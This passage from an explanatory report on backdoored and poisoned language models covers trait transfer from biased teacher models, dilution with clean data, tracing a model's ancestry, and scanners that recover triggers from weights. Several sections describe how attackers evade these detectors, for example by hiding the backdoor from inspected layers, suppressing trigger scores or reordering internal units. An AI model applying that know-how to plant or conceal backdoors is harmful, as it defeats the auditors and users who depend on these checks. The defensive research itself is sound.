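|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 100% | 10% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 100% | 80% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 100% | 0% |
| Clean Gemma 3, for comparison | 30% | 10% |

An audit can raise an alarm without identifying what is wrong. For the constant preference, Reagan appeared in GPT-5's explanations in 40% of the audits of GPT-4.1 and 30% of those of Gemma, but never for the other two students. For the triggered preference, neither Reagan nor Catholicism appeared in any explanation, even in the Gemma audits, which raised many alarms.

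None of the four questions contained the trigger, so the weak results for the backdoor are not surprising. The questions were also very general. The Gemma student named Reagan 92% of the time when asked about presidents, so an auditor working through a list of common subjects would easily have found the constant preference. To find the triggered preference, the auditor would have had to ask about religion while mentioning Reagan.

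Petri, a tool in which one model questions another at length, did worse than the four questions. It gave students with the constant preference scores of 6.2 to 7.8 and the clean model 6.4, on a scale of 0 to 10 for how much attention a model needed.

### Whether clean data dilutes the poison

In the main experiments, every training example came from the biased teacher. Developers often combine a published dataset with others, which would dilute the poison, so Draganov and colleagues also tested different mixtures of poisoned and clean examples. When 40% of the examples were poisoned, a preference for Catholicism passed equally well from 2,000 poisoned examples in a set of 5,000 and from 4,000 in a set of 10,000.

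The type of prompt also mattered. With 5,000 poisoned answers to very open-ended prompts, such as requests for a story, the student named Catholicism more than half the time, compared with less than 20% of the time with the same number of answers to moderately open-ended prompts. A more open-ended prompt gives the teacher more choices, and each choice may reflect its preference.

Dilution could therefore be a practical defence against this kind of preference, if the developer has enough clean data. Alpaca's 52,000 examples would make up about 5% of a million-example mixture, far below the 40% in this test.

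For backdoors, however, the evidence suggests that adding clean data offers little protection. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on datasets of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor hardly changed across this range. They found the same pattern in fine-tuning. If it also holds for students of backdoored teachers, the 150 triggered prompts that gave many of Sumit and colleagues' students a backdoor might have been enough in a much larger dataset.

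A comment on the LessWrong forum post *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* offers an explanation for the difference. A constant preference affects answers to all sorts of questions, so every clean answer trains the model to respond without it. Clean examples don't contain a backdoor's trigger, so they weaken the backdoor only as a side effect, as in the experiments on fine-tuned base models.

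Draganov and colleagues' results give the explanation some support. The preference passed less well when they added clean examples to a set of poisoned answers to open-ended questions than when they added poisoned answers to narrow questions such as arithmetic. A reply to the comment suggests that the clean examples counteracted the preference. But the poisoned answers to narrow questions might also have strengthened it slightly, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. A better test would vary the amount of clean data in the version with the Reagan trigger. If the explanation is right, extra clean data should weaken that backdoor less than it weakens a constant preference.

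A commenter on an earlier post, *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, guesses that mixing this kind of data with ordinary examples of helpful and harmless answers would make it hard to produce a model that blatantly misbehaves, but is less confident about subliminal learning proper. None of Draganov and colleagues' targets involved blatant misbehaviour, so their experiments provide little evidence for or against the guess.

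### Goblins in recycled training data

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless habit that got into training data the company reused. After the release of GPT-5.1, mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175% and mentions of "gremlin" by 52%. By GPT-5.4, the habit was most common in answers to users who had selected a "Nerdy" personality. These made up 2.5% of all answers but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, a rate per answer about 78 times that of all other answers.

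OpenAI traced the habit to reinforcement learning. In 76.2% of the datasets the company checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same task. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but as training went on, mentions of the creatures also became more common without those instructions, by nearly the same proportion.

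Some of the model's answers then became fine-tuning examples, which gave the habit another way to spread. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples containing the words "goblin" and "gremlin", as well as unusually many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though OpenAI never released GPT-5.5 with the Nerdy personality.

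The case shows that a habit can get into recycled data without anyone noticing and reappear in a later model. It is less clear how much of the habit came from the recycled answers. GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI had found the cause, so the faulty reward might also have affected it directly. OpenAI doesn't report a comparison with a model trained without the recycled answers, and all the figures come from OpenAI itself.

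Nobody planted the goblin habit, and it had no hidden trigger. The Nerdy instructions were a kind of condition, but the habit soon appeared without them, which made it easier to notice. Goblins are also easy to search for, so OpenAI could remove examples with creature words from its training data. Similar filtering did not stop the Reagan preference, which still passed after Draganov and colleagues had removed every obvious reference to him from their data.

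OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training, which made the habit harder to fix. The company had to add an instruction for Codex, its coding tool, telling the model not to mention goblins or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction.

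## Whether a model's ancestry can be established

OpenAI could trace the goblins in its models' output because it could examine its own rewards, datasets and models. Outsiders have to start with what the developer declares, and can then check some of it by comparing models. These checks are fairly good at linking a fine-tuned model to its base, at least when the models are small and nobody is hiding the link. They reveal much less about which teacher models were used to train it.

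### What developers declare

On Hugging Face, a developer can name a model's base in its model card (the model's description page). Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, point out that this entry is optional and self-reported, and that the site has no way of verifying it. Errors can occur without bad faith, since a developer may forget the entry or get it wrong, and somebody else may upload another copy of the model.

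It is hard to measure how incomplete these entries are, since many of the models with no fine-tuning parent listed don't have one. The entries also don't cover teacher models, so even a complete set would leave out that route of inheritance.

### How Composer 2's base came to light

A company that sells access to a model through its own product doesn't have to publish a model card. Cursor launched Composer 2 on 19 March 2026 with a post that gave the model's prices and benchmark scores but didn't name its base model, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026).

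Within hours, a developer known as Fynn had identified the base model. According to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, Fynn routed Cursor's traffic through a local program that could read it and saw the model's identifier in plain text. Financial Express' *Cursor Composer 2-Kimi K2.5 controversy* gives the identifier as "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". The Chinese company Moonshot AI had released Kimi K2.5 in January. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead credits Kimi employees with the discovery.

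Cursor confirmed the connection. Its vice president Lee Robinson said that about a quarter of the computing used for the final model went into the base and the rest into Cursor's own training. Moonshot said in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through the hosting company Fireworks under an authorised commercial partnership. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger called the failure to name the base "a miss" and promised to name it next time. Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2*, on Cursor's own site, later named Kimi K2.5. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) reported that Composer 2.5, released in May, started from the same saved weights.

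Nothing in these accounts suggests that Kimi K2.5 has a backdoor. But if someone had announced one on launch day, Cursor's customers could not have learned from the launch post that the warning applied to them. The discovery of the model's ancestry also depended on a label that Cursor could have changed without altering the model.

The Decoder suspects that Cursor kept quiet about its base model because naming it would have meant admitting it couldn't build a leading model of its own. Companies can have commercial reasons like this to hide a model's ancestry even if they don't know of any backdoor. An attacker who has poisoned a popular base model would benefit from their silence without having to arrange it.

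### Tests that don't rely on the developer

Four groups have developed ways to check a model's ancestry directly. Nikolić and colleagues compare models' answers. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) compares their weights. Ogawa and colleagues look at the probabilities that models assign to chosen texts. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines weights with responses to test inputs.

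| Test | What the tester needs | Models tested | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikolić and colleagues | Answers to prompts | 30 million to 4 billion weights | Which candidate is the probable parent |
| Thakur and Khoury | The weights of both models, which must have the same depth and width | Small networks, and public models of about 7 billion weights | Whether two models share an ancestor |
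| Ogawa and colleagues | Log-probabilities for chosen texts, the original base and a list of possible fine-tuning tasks | 3 to 8 billion weights | A family tree with the direction of each link |
| Shang and colleagues | The weights of both models, the parent's initial weights and test inputs | Image classifiers, image generators and language models | How many generations apart two models are |

Only the first of these would be practical for most closed products, because their developers don't release weights and often don't expose probabilities.

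### Comparing answers

Nikolić and colleagues start with short random prompts that are hard to continue predictably. "To be or not to" would be useless, because almost any model would continue it with "be". The tester records only the first token that the suspect, its possible parents and the unrelated control models give in reply. The similarity of two models is

*μ* = number of prompts with matching first tokens / total number of prompts

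No particular value of *μ* proves descent. In one of the benchmarks, the two most similar pretrained models chose the same token 64% of the time. What matters is how far the best match leads the others. For two similarities *μ*₁ and *μ*₂, measured on *T* prompts each, the standard statistic is

*z* = (*μ*₁ − *μ*₂) / √[2*m*(1 − *m*)/*T*]

where *m* is the average of the two. Suppose a suspect model matches a possible parent on 45% of prompts and the next most similar model on 40%. With 300 prompts, *z* is about 1.2, and chance alone would produce a lead this large about 11% of the time. With 3,000 prompts, *z* is about 3.9, and chance would do so less than once in 10,000 tries. The test names a parent only if the leading candidate passes this comparison with every other model, after a correction that limits the overall risk of a chance result to 5%.

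The researchers tried the test on more than 600 models from Hugging Face. The table shows its precision (the share of its positive results that were correct) and its recall (the share of true descendants it found).

| Prompts per model | Models of 1 to 4 billion weights | Models below 1 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% precision, 81% recall | 95% precision, 56% recall |
| 1,000 | 99% precision, 86% recall | 94% precision, 68% recall |
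| 2,000 | 98% precision, 89% recall | 92% precision, 77% recall |

With 3,000 prompts, recall was 89% for the larger models and 82% for the smaller ones, and precision was between 90% and 95%. With more prompts, the test detects weaker similarities, but some of those similarities come from similar training data instead of descent, so precision falls as recall rises. A tester who pays for each query can choose prompts on which the known models tend to disagree, and about 500 of these worked as well as 3,000 random ones.

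Suppose an organisation runs 1,000 models and 200 of them descend from a poisoned base. At 85% recall, the test finds 170 of these and misses 30. At 92% precision, those 170 are 92% of all the models it flags, so it flags about 185, including 15 that don't descend from the base. The organisation would waste effort on those 15 and keep using the 30 missed models, which might have the backdoor.

The false alarms are the easier problem. When Nikolić and colleagues tested for one suspected parent instead of searching among many, precision rose to nearly 100% and recall stayed about the same. An organisation that has just learned that a base model is poisoned can run this narrower test, but it would still miss about 30 descendants.

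A broad search could produce more false alarms than the benchmarks suggest. In the example, the test wrongly flags 15 of the 800 unrelated models, or about 1.9%. If only 20 of the 1,000 models were descendants and this rate stayed the same, the test would find 17 of them and wrongly flag about 18 others. In the benchmark of smaller models, 383 of the 531 models were derivatives, a far higher share than many organisations would have.

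The test's precision also depends heavily on the choice of control models. With only four randomly chosen controls, it fell to 55% for the larger models and below 10% for the smaller ones, which included specialised medical and coding models. Two unrelated coding models may resemble each other because both write code, and unless the controls include other coding models, the test can misclassify this resemblance as descent.

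The published accuracy is a poor guide to whether the test would have exposed Composer 2. Kimi K2.5 is far larger than any model in the benchmarks, and most of the computing behind Composer 2 went into further training of the base model. Nikolić and colleagues acknowledge that heavy training can erase the similarities the test relies on. They didn't test deliberate disguises, such as adding noise to a model's answers.

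### Comparing weights

Weights provide stronger evidence of descent, if the tester can get them. A language model consists of many blocks, each of which adds a correction to the numbers it receives. One table of weights in the block, *W*in, expands these numbers into a longer list, and another, *W*out, converts the list back to the original length. Thakur and Khoury multiply the two tables to get a square table, *M* = *W*out*W*in.

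These products have similar diagonals even in unrelated models, because of how such networks learn. Thakur and Khoury therefore subtract the average diagonal entry from each entry on the diagonal:

*E* = *M* − (tr(*M*)/*d*) · *I*

Here tr(*M*) is the sum of the diagonal entries, *d* is the number of rows, and *I* is a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. They then calculate the cosine similarity between the *E* of matching blocks in the two models and average it over all blocks.

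The next table shows this for models with one block and two rows. A semicolon separates the rows, and each similarity is to the reference model.

| Model | *M* | *E* | Similarity of *M* | Similarity of *E* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | (3, 1; 0, 1) | (1, 1; 0, −1) | 1 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned descendant | (3.1, 0.9; 0.1, 0.9) | (1.1, 0.9; 0.1, −1.1) | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| Unrelated model | (2, 0; 1, 2) | (0, 0; 1, 0) | 0.80 | 0 |

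The subtraction removes the unrelated model's misleading similarity but hardly changes the descendant's. The effect is much smaller in real models. For small versions of GPT-2, the subtraction reduced the similarity between unrelated models from 0.027 to 0.0015.

Among these GPT-2 models, fine-tuned descendants scored 0.98 on average, and even those with 70% of their weights removed scored at least 0.855. No unrelated model scored above 0.004. Among larger public models, two descendants of Llama 2 7B (its chat version and Vicuna) scored above 0.99, while seven independently trained models with the same architecture scored 0.0004 or less.

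Code Llama, which Meta made by training Llama 2 on a large amount of additional text, scored 0.336. Of these models, it is the closest comparison for Composer 2, which also went through continued pretraining. A tester with Composer 2's weights could therefore quite possibly have linked it to Kimi K2.5, but outsiders don't have those weights.

The method also resists some simple disguises. A developer can reorder the units inside a block without changing what the model does. This destroys about 95% of the signal for a simple comparison of weights but doesn't affect *M*, because the changes to the two tables cancel out when they are multiplied. A developer could instead train a model to look unrelated. In one experiment on small networks, lowering the score to the detection threshold reduced performance by 1.5%, and getting it reliably below the threshold reduced performance by 12%. The loss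 may differ for a large language model.

The threshold is the highest score among a set of independently trained models. With *n* such models, an unrelated model is formally guaranteed to have at most a 1 in (*n* + 1) chance of exceeding it. The Llama 2 comparison used seven, which gives 1 in 8 and would be weak evidence alone. The seven also include two versions each of OpenLLaMA and Baichuan, so they may not be fully independent. The gap between 0.336 and 0.0004 is much more persuasive than the guarantee.

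### Which model came first

A high score in this weight test doesn't show which model is the parent, and two models fine-tuned from the same base would also score highly. The direction of descent matters because a backdoor planted in a child can't be passed back to its parent.

Ogawa and colleagues infer direction from the fact that fine-tuning makes a model better at predicting its training examples, and that its children partly keep this improvement. Their method, TRACE-Edge, considers every possible parent and child. For each fine-tuning task, it subtracts the average log-probability per token that the parent gives to a set of examples from the one that the child gives. If the two really are parent and child, there should be one clear increase, for the task used to make the child, and little change elsewhere. The score for each pair is therefore

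*s* = largest increase − the greater of (second-largest increase, largest decrease)

Suppose developers fine-tune a base model R on mathematics to make model A, then fine-tune A on translation to make model B.

| Proposed parent and child | Change for mathematics | Change for translation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| R and A | +0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| A and B | 0 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| R and B | +0.8 | +0.5 | 0.3 |
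| B and A | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

TRACE-Edge chooses the tree with the highest total. The true tree, from R to A to B, scores 1.3. A tree in which both A and B come directly from R scores 1.1, and one from R to B to A scores −0.2.

The researchers tested this on 25 trees they had built, each with seven or nine models. TRACE-Edge identified the correct parent 74% of the time when it used the actual fine-tuning examples and 56% of the time when it used other examples of the same kind. A method based on matching outputs was right 62% of the time with the actual examples and 51% with the others. Naming the original base as every model's parent would have been right 32% of the time. In the trees built from the 8-billion-weight Llama model, TRACE-Edge was right only 23% of the time without the actual examples, which is worse than always naming the base.

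The method also assumes that the tester has every model in the tree and that each model has only one parent. Neither assumption holds on Hugging Face, where developers merge models and delete old ones. By comparing weights, the researchers recovered every link in their trees, but they could not tell which model in each pair was the parent. TRACE-Edge is therefore most useful when the tester has the training examples but not the weights, for instance when a company hires a contractor to fine-tune a model on the company's data.

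Shang and colleagues estimate how many generations separate two models. They calculate the weights of an artificial third model:

*θ*Δ = *θ*₀ + *θ*P − *θ*C

*θ*P and *θ*C are the weights of the supposed parent and child, and *θ*₀ is the parent's weights before training. The artificial model represents what the child lost or changed. If the child does descend from the parent, the artificial model's responses to test inputs, combined with the child's, should resemble the parent's. A small trained network combines the responses and scores the resemblance.

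For one type of image classifier, scores clustered at 0.83–0.88 between a model and its parent, 0.54–0.57 between a model and its grandparent, and 0.39–0.45 between a model and its great-grandparent. Unrelated models mostly scored below 0.20. An auditor could treat a mid-range score as a sign that an unrecorded model lies between two known ones, and that somebody might have added a backdoor at that step.

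This test needs the parent's initial weights, so it is better suited to ownership disputes than to tracing a backdoor. A developer who thinks a rival has stolen its model has good reason to supply those weights, but an attacker who published a poisoned base model does not.

### Finding teachers and datasets

These tests can find no link between a student model and a teacher that passed a backdoor on to it. In Thakur and Khoury's experiments, students that learned from a teacher but started from fresh weights scored 0.002 on average, about the same as the 0.003 for unrelated models. This result was correct, because the students had not inherited any weights. But if DeepSeek-R1 turned out to have a backdoor, a weight test on a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers would show only that the model came from Qwen.

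Comparing two models' answers might reveal some trace of a teacher, since distillation makes a student behave more like it. In the same experiments, however, distillation made the student and teacher agree on the most likely next token only 1.4 percentage points more often. If unrelated models agreed on 40% of prompts, a tester would need nearly 7,000 prompts to have an even chance of getting a statistically significant result from a difference that small. Longer or more thorough distillation would presumably leave a clearer trace.

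The student's base model would also make its teacher harder to identify, because the test by Nikolić and colleagues names only the most similar candidate, which would probably be the base. The test's recall of 80% to 90% applies to models that developers customised directly, so it doesn't estimate how often the test would identify a teacher. Researchers could measure that by training many students from one base on the same questions, with answers from different teachers, and checking how often a test picked the right teacher.

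A tester who already suspects a particular dataset has a better chance. Ogawa and colleagues checked whether a model assigned higher probabilities to examples from each of seven fine-tuning datasets than its original base did. When they used the actual training examples, the check correctly indicated in 193 of 224 cases (86%) whether the model or one of its ancestors had trained on the dataset. If the dataset is public and its documentation names the model that wrote it, identifying the dataset also identifies the teacher.

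This is harder when a developer takes only the questions from a public set and has a new teacher answer them, because the tester won't have the new answers. The tester could ask each suspected teacher the same questions, then check which teacher's answers increased most in probability from the base model to the student. Ogawa and colleagues didn't try this, and it might fail if several teachers write similar answers. It would also require access to the right version of the teacher, which its developer may have withdrawn by the time anyone investigates.

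## Whether knowing the ancestry would expose an inherited trigger

A record of a model's ancestors doesn't contain their triggers. How much the record helps someone find a backdoor depends on whether they already know the trigger, suspect an ancestor without knowing its trigger, or have no reason to suspect anything.

### When the trigger is known

Suppose researchers announce that a popular base model has a backdoor, and they publish the trigger. A company runs 1,000 models, and 400 of them descend from that base. The backdoor still works in half of the 400, which we can call carriers. The company's records identify 70% of the descendants. If the gaps in the records have nothing to do with whether the backdoor survived, the models divide like this:

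| Group | Models | Carriers |
|---|---|---|
| Descendants in the records | 280 | 140 |
| Descendants missing from the records | 120 | 60 |
| Unrelated models | 600 | 0 |

The company can't tell the last two groups apart. It tests the 280 models on its list, finds 140 carriers, and misses the 60 carriers among the other 720 models.

Here the records mainly save time. Half of the listed models are carriers, compared with one in twelve of the rest, so it makes sense to test the listed models first. But trying a known trigger takes little effort, so a company with access to all 1,000 models should eventually test them all. If it can't, testing 30 unlisted models at random would give it about a 93% chance of finding at least one carrier, which would prove that the records are incomplete. The list is more valuable to people who can't run the models, such as a customer deciding which suppliers to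 question.

### When only the ancestor is under suspicion

Suppose the company learns that an attacker had access to the base model's developer, but nobody knows the trigger. The list still contains 280 models, and the company has no quick way to find the 140 carriers. It could search the base model for the trigger instead of searching all 280 descendants. If it finds the trigger, it can test every model it runs.

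Some of the best methods for finding an unknown trigger compare a model with its parent. This narrows the search, because fine-tuning leaves most of the model unchanged, but it also hides any backdoor that the parent and child share.

For example, suppose a weight is 1.0 in a clean model. An attacker's training raises it to 1.5, and a company that downloads the poisoned model raises it to 1.6 with its own fine-tuning. Comparing the company's model with the poisoned parent shows a change of 0.1, all of it from the company's training. Only a comparison with the clean model includes the attacker's change of 0.5.

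Auditors therefore need a version of the model from before the attack. If the attacker fine-tuned a clean public model and published the result, the original still exists, and auditors could find it with good records. If the attacker poisoned the pretraining data, there may never have been a clean version. An unrelated base model is no substitute, because nearly all of its weights would differ even without an attack.

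The blind spot matters much less for backdoors that come from a teacher or a dataset. A student acquires such a backdoor during its own training, so its base model is a clean reference unless that base was also poisoned. Comparing a model with its parent is therefore best suited to backdoors inherited through teachers and datasets, the routes that ancestry tests have the most trouble detecting.

### Reading a trigger from the weights

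Khilar tested how much such a comparison reveals when the parent is clean. The method never runs the suspect model. It subtracts a trusted model's weights from the suspect's, which leaves a table of changes, Δ*W*, for each part of the model it examines. For every token *k* in the vocabulary, it then calculates

*σ*(*k*) = ‖Δ*W* *x*(*k*)‖

*x*(*k*) is the vector (list of numbers) that represents the token when it reaches that part of the base model, and the double bars mean the length of the resulting vector. A large value means that fine-tuning changed how the model reacts to that token.

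Some tokens get large values after any fine-tuning. Khilar corrects for this by making the same measurement on pairs of clean models fine-tuned from the same base:

*z*(*k*) = (*σ*(*k*) − clean average for *k*) / (clean standard deviation for *k*)

Suppose "the" has a value of 9 in the suspect, and its clean average is 8.8 with a standard deviation of 0.4. Its *z* is only 0.5. If "ledger" has a value of 3, and its clean average is 1 with a standard deviation of 0.25, its *z* is 8, so it is a much better candidate. In one comparison, the method found all three triggers with this correction and none without it.

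For the model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the top candidate out of 49,152 tokens was "ledger". An auditor could then try phrases containing that word. The top candidate was part of the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar counted in two small models with quite different designs.

The same scores can also indicate whether a model has a backdoor. At first this produced false alarms for two of six clean models, both fine-tuned at an unusually low learning rate. Rescaling the weight changes eliminated these false alarms, and the method still detected every backdoored model in that test.

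Attackers who knew about the method could defeat it. When they kept the backdoor out of the layers that the method reads and disguised those layers, the method failed on all 16 models. It also failed on all eight models that Khilar had trained to keep the trigger's score low, although their backdoors still worked every time. In those eight, the trigger was the top candidate at some point in the model, so a longer list of candidates might have included it, but Khilar didn't measure how many more false alarms a longer list would cause. None of the models had more than about half a billion weights, so it is unclear how well the method would work on the models that companies use.

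Khilar assumes the base model is clean and did not test a poisoned one. If the base had a backdoor, so would the suspect, the trusted model and the clean models used for the correction. The subtraction would remove most of the evidence, though a trace might remain if fine-tuning had weakened the backdoor more in some of these models than in others.

A trace in the weights also doesn't prove that a backdoor still works. One of Khilar's models had lost its backdoor through later training, but the method still identified its trigger. Comparing the company's 280 listed models with a clean original might therefore reveal the right trigger even from some of the 140 in which it no longer works. The company could then try that trigger on all its models.

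### Larger models and misleading matches

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared several methods on a Qwen model with four billion weights. These methods also assume a clean base. Each produces a ranked list of words that should describe what fine-tuning changed. For a backdoor that makes a model talk about whales, "whale" should be near the top.

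The best method, which translates changes in the weights into words, ranked a word for the planted behaviour among its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. The researchers knew which word to look for, but a real auditor would have to recognise it among words unrelated to a backdoor.

They also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. When they looked for words that the changed weights respond to, the trigger ranked as high in a control model as in the backdoored one. A high-ranking phrase may therefore just be one the model often saw in training, such as a product name, so an auditor still has to check whether it changes the model's behaviour.

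No method resisted every evasion. Comparing outputs or internal activations failed when the researchers trained the backdoored model to behave like its base on ordinary prompts. Comparing weights still worked then, but failed after a simple reordering of the model's internal units. Such reordering doesn't affect Thakur and Khoury's ancestry test, so an auditor might identify a model's parent and still not find what changed.

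### Reading an acquired trait from a LoRA update

A LoRA add-on is the difference between a student and its base, so an auditor can examine it directly. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* introduces a "weight lens" for doing this with students trained only on numbers. To look for ideas that the add-on promotes, the lens scores each word by how strongly the add-on can push the model's activations towards that word. Khilar's method instead looks for inputs that the changed weights respond to.

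The researchers applied the lens to 30 students whose teachers had a preference for one animal or colour. That animal or colour ranked first among 12,688 English words for 24 students and in the top ten for all 30. Most of the other six students had teachers that preferred cats, and for those students "kitten" ranked first.

The lens did better than questioning the students. When the researchers limited the choice to 30 animals or 30 colours, the lens ranked the right one first for 25 students. Picking the answer whose probability had risen most after training identified the trait in only five, because related answers such as "scarlet" often rose more than the trait itself. Comparing each student with other students instead of the base model raised the number identified to 17.

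Some word always ranks first, even in a student without a trait, so the researchers also needed a way to tell whether a student had one. They compared each student's scores with those of ten students whose teachers had no special preference. A threshold that caught 90% of the students with traits flagged none of these ten.

The lens was less reliable when the teacher hated something. The hated animal or colour wasn't in the top ten for any of the 19 students of such teachers, and words such as "coward" and "stressful" ranked highest. Removing the highest-scoring word's contribution and searching again, up to 20 times, revealed the hated animal or colour for ten of the 19.

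These were all simple traits without triggers. For a backdoor such as Dubiński and colleagues' French one, the lens might show that a student had learned something about French, but not that a female name triggers the backdoor. A natural next test would be to combine the lens with a method that looks for triggers, such as Khilar's.

Once a developer has merged the add-on into the model's weights, the auditor needs lineage records to identify the exact base model and recover the change. This kind of audit would still miss a trait that the base model already had, because the add-on contains only what the student learned in that round of training.

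### Scanners that need no clean reference

Because of this blind spot, someone who suspects a base model needs a method that can examine that model on its own. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes such a method, a scanner developed at Microsoft. It requires the model's weights, but not a clean version of the model or knowledge of the trigger.

The scanner relies on models' tendency to memorise the poisoned examples they were trained on. It first gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and has it generate text with 510 sampling settings. It then looks for strings that recur in the output and tests whether they affect the model as a trigger would. A trigger tends to make the model's answers more predictable and very different from its usual ones, while the attention layers carry unusually little information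 from the trigger to the rest of the prompt. Finally, the scanner checks whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's behaviour.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested it on models with two kinds of backdoor. One made a model repeat a hostile sentence and the other made it write insecure code.

| Model | Hostile sentence detected | Insecure code detected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 5 of 6 | – |
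| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 4 of 6 | – |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 of 12 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 3 of 3 | – |
| Two backdoored models from Hugging Face | 2 of 2 | – |

In total, the scanner detected 36 of the 41 backdoors that produced the hostile sentence and flagged none of the 13 clean models. In the five models it missed, it either failed to isolate the trigger from the generated text or didn't rank it among the ten best candidates. With only 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21%, so the result doesn't show how the scanner would perform on thousands of models.

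The scanner often needs to find only part of the trigger. In the Gemma models, a single token from the five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. But Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could train a model to ignore incomplete or inexact triggers.

Other researchers have since found cases that the scanner would probably miss. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) ran the scanner on 18 models that misbehaved on a whole type of task, with no trigger phrase. The scanner found no trigger in any of them, and their highest detection score was 0.24, below a clean model's 0.38. But it detected two of four models that had explicit triggers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a backdoor triggered by an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts related to Harry Potter,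 and it would not have activated the backdoor.

A trigger defined by meaning is also hard to recover by other methods. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* looked for internal changes that would make a model perform the suspicious action, then tried to interpret those changes as a trigger. This worked for toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Other scanners that work without a clean reference can produce many false alarms. In a small test, an early version of the scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) identified all three backdoored models but also flagged all five clean models as suspicious. Some of the backdoored models had a reference available, so the detections only partly show how well the scanner works without one.

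Scanning a descendant for memorised poison may be much less effective than scanning the ancestor. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested models that had been trained directly on poisoned examples. A student that acquired a backdoor from its teacher's logits on clean prompts would not have been trained on such examples, so a scan would find none. Fine-tuning might also erase a descendant's memory of the examples without removing the backdoor. An auditor could use lineage records to identify which ancestor to scan instead. Scanning the ancestor wouldn't help with dormant backdoors like those of Jin and colleagues, which become active only after fine-tuning.

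### When nobody suspects anything

A lineage record doesn't show whether an ancestor was poisoned. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) describes how an auditor who receives a model of unknown training history may treat it as benign and do nothing to remove a backdoor. Knowing the base model's name wouldn't change this unless somebody had already found a problem with that base model.

Routine scanning could raise the first alarm, but false alarms are a much bigger problem when backdoors are rare. *TokenScanner* (2026), which examines LoRA add-ons for image generators, detected 96.55% of backdoored add-ons and wrongly flagged 10.95% of clean ones. It ranked the real trigger first in 89.40% of cases. Suppose a scanner for language models had the same rates of detection and false alarms:

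| Models scanned | Carriers flagged | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The 280 known descendants, with 140 carriers | 135 | 15 |
| 1,000 models with no suspected ancestor, with 10 carriers | 10 | 108 |

About nine in ten flagged descendants are carriers, compared with fewer than one in ten flagged models in the general search. An imperfect scanner is much more useful when investigators already suspect a particular ancestor. When they don't, lineage records can still help them decide which ancestors to scan first.

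### Removing a backdoor without finding the trigger

If scanning fails, a developer might still be able to remove the backdoor. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) found in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* that training a model to ignore one trigger sometimes disabled others. They studied six models from three families, with up to eight backdoors in each. The backdoors made the model switch to French or German, write in capitals or lower case, express positive or negative feelings, or produce one of two fixed sentences.

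The removal method inserted a backdoor's trigger into ordinary text and trained the model to continue as though the trigger weren't there. Only 1% of the training examples contained the trigger. In an 8-billion-weight Llama model, removing the German backdoor also suppressed the French one, as did removing either of the backdoors that changed the case of letters. Training on the same amount of clean text, about 84 million tokens, left the backdoors intact, so the suppression wasn't just forgetting caused by further training.

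It didn't work for every combination. The two fixed-sentence backdoors still worked nearly every time after the researchers removed other kinds, although removing a fixed-sentence backdoor weakened some of the others. The effect of removing one fixed-sentence backdoor on the other depended on which one the researchers removed. Bouger and colleagues suggest that these backdoors may rely on a broader or more robust mechanism. These uneven results are a serious limitation for a defender, who wouldn't know which kind of backdoor an attacker had planted.

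The developers of Gaperon, another model family, planted the French and German backdoors during pretraining. Removing one of these also removed the other. Removing the lower-case backdoor, which Bouger and colleagues had added later, weakened both. So removing a backdoor from one stage of training can weaken those from another, which matters when a backdoor has been in a base model from the start.

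Bouger and colleagues could largely predict which backdoors would disappear together by comparing the internal changes caused by each removal. A defender can't do this for an unknown backdoor, because the comparison requires removing that backdoor first. The triggers in the main experiments were all three unusual words in a row, so the models may partly have learned to ignore any such sequence. When the researchers replaced one trigger with ten owl emojis, removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji one. But those two backdoors had little connection in the original test either, so this result doesn't settle how much the trigger's form matters.

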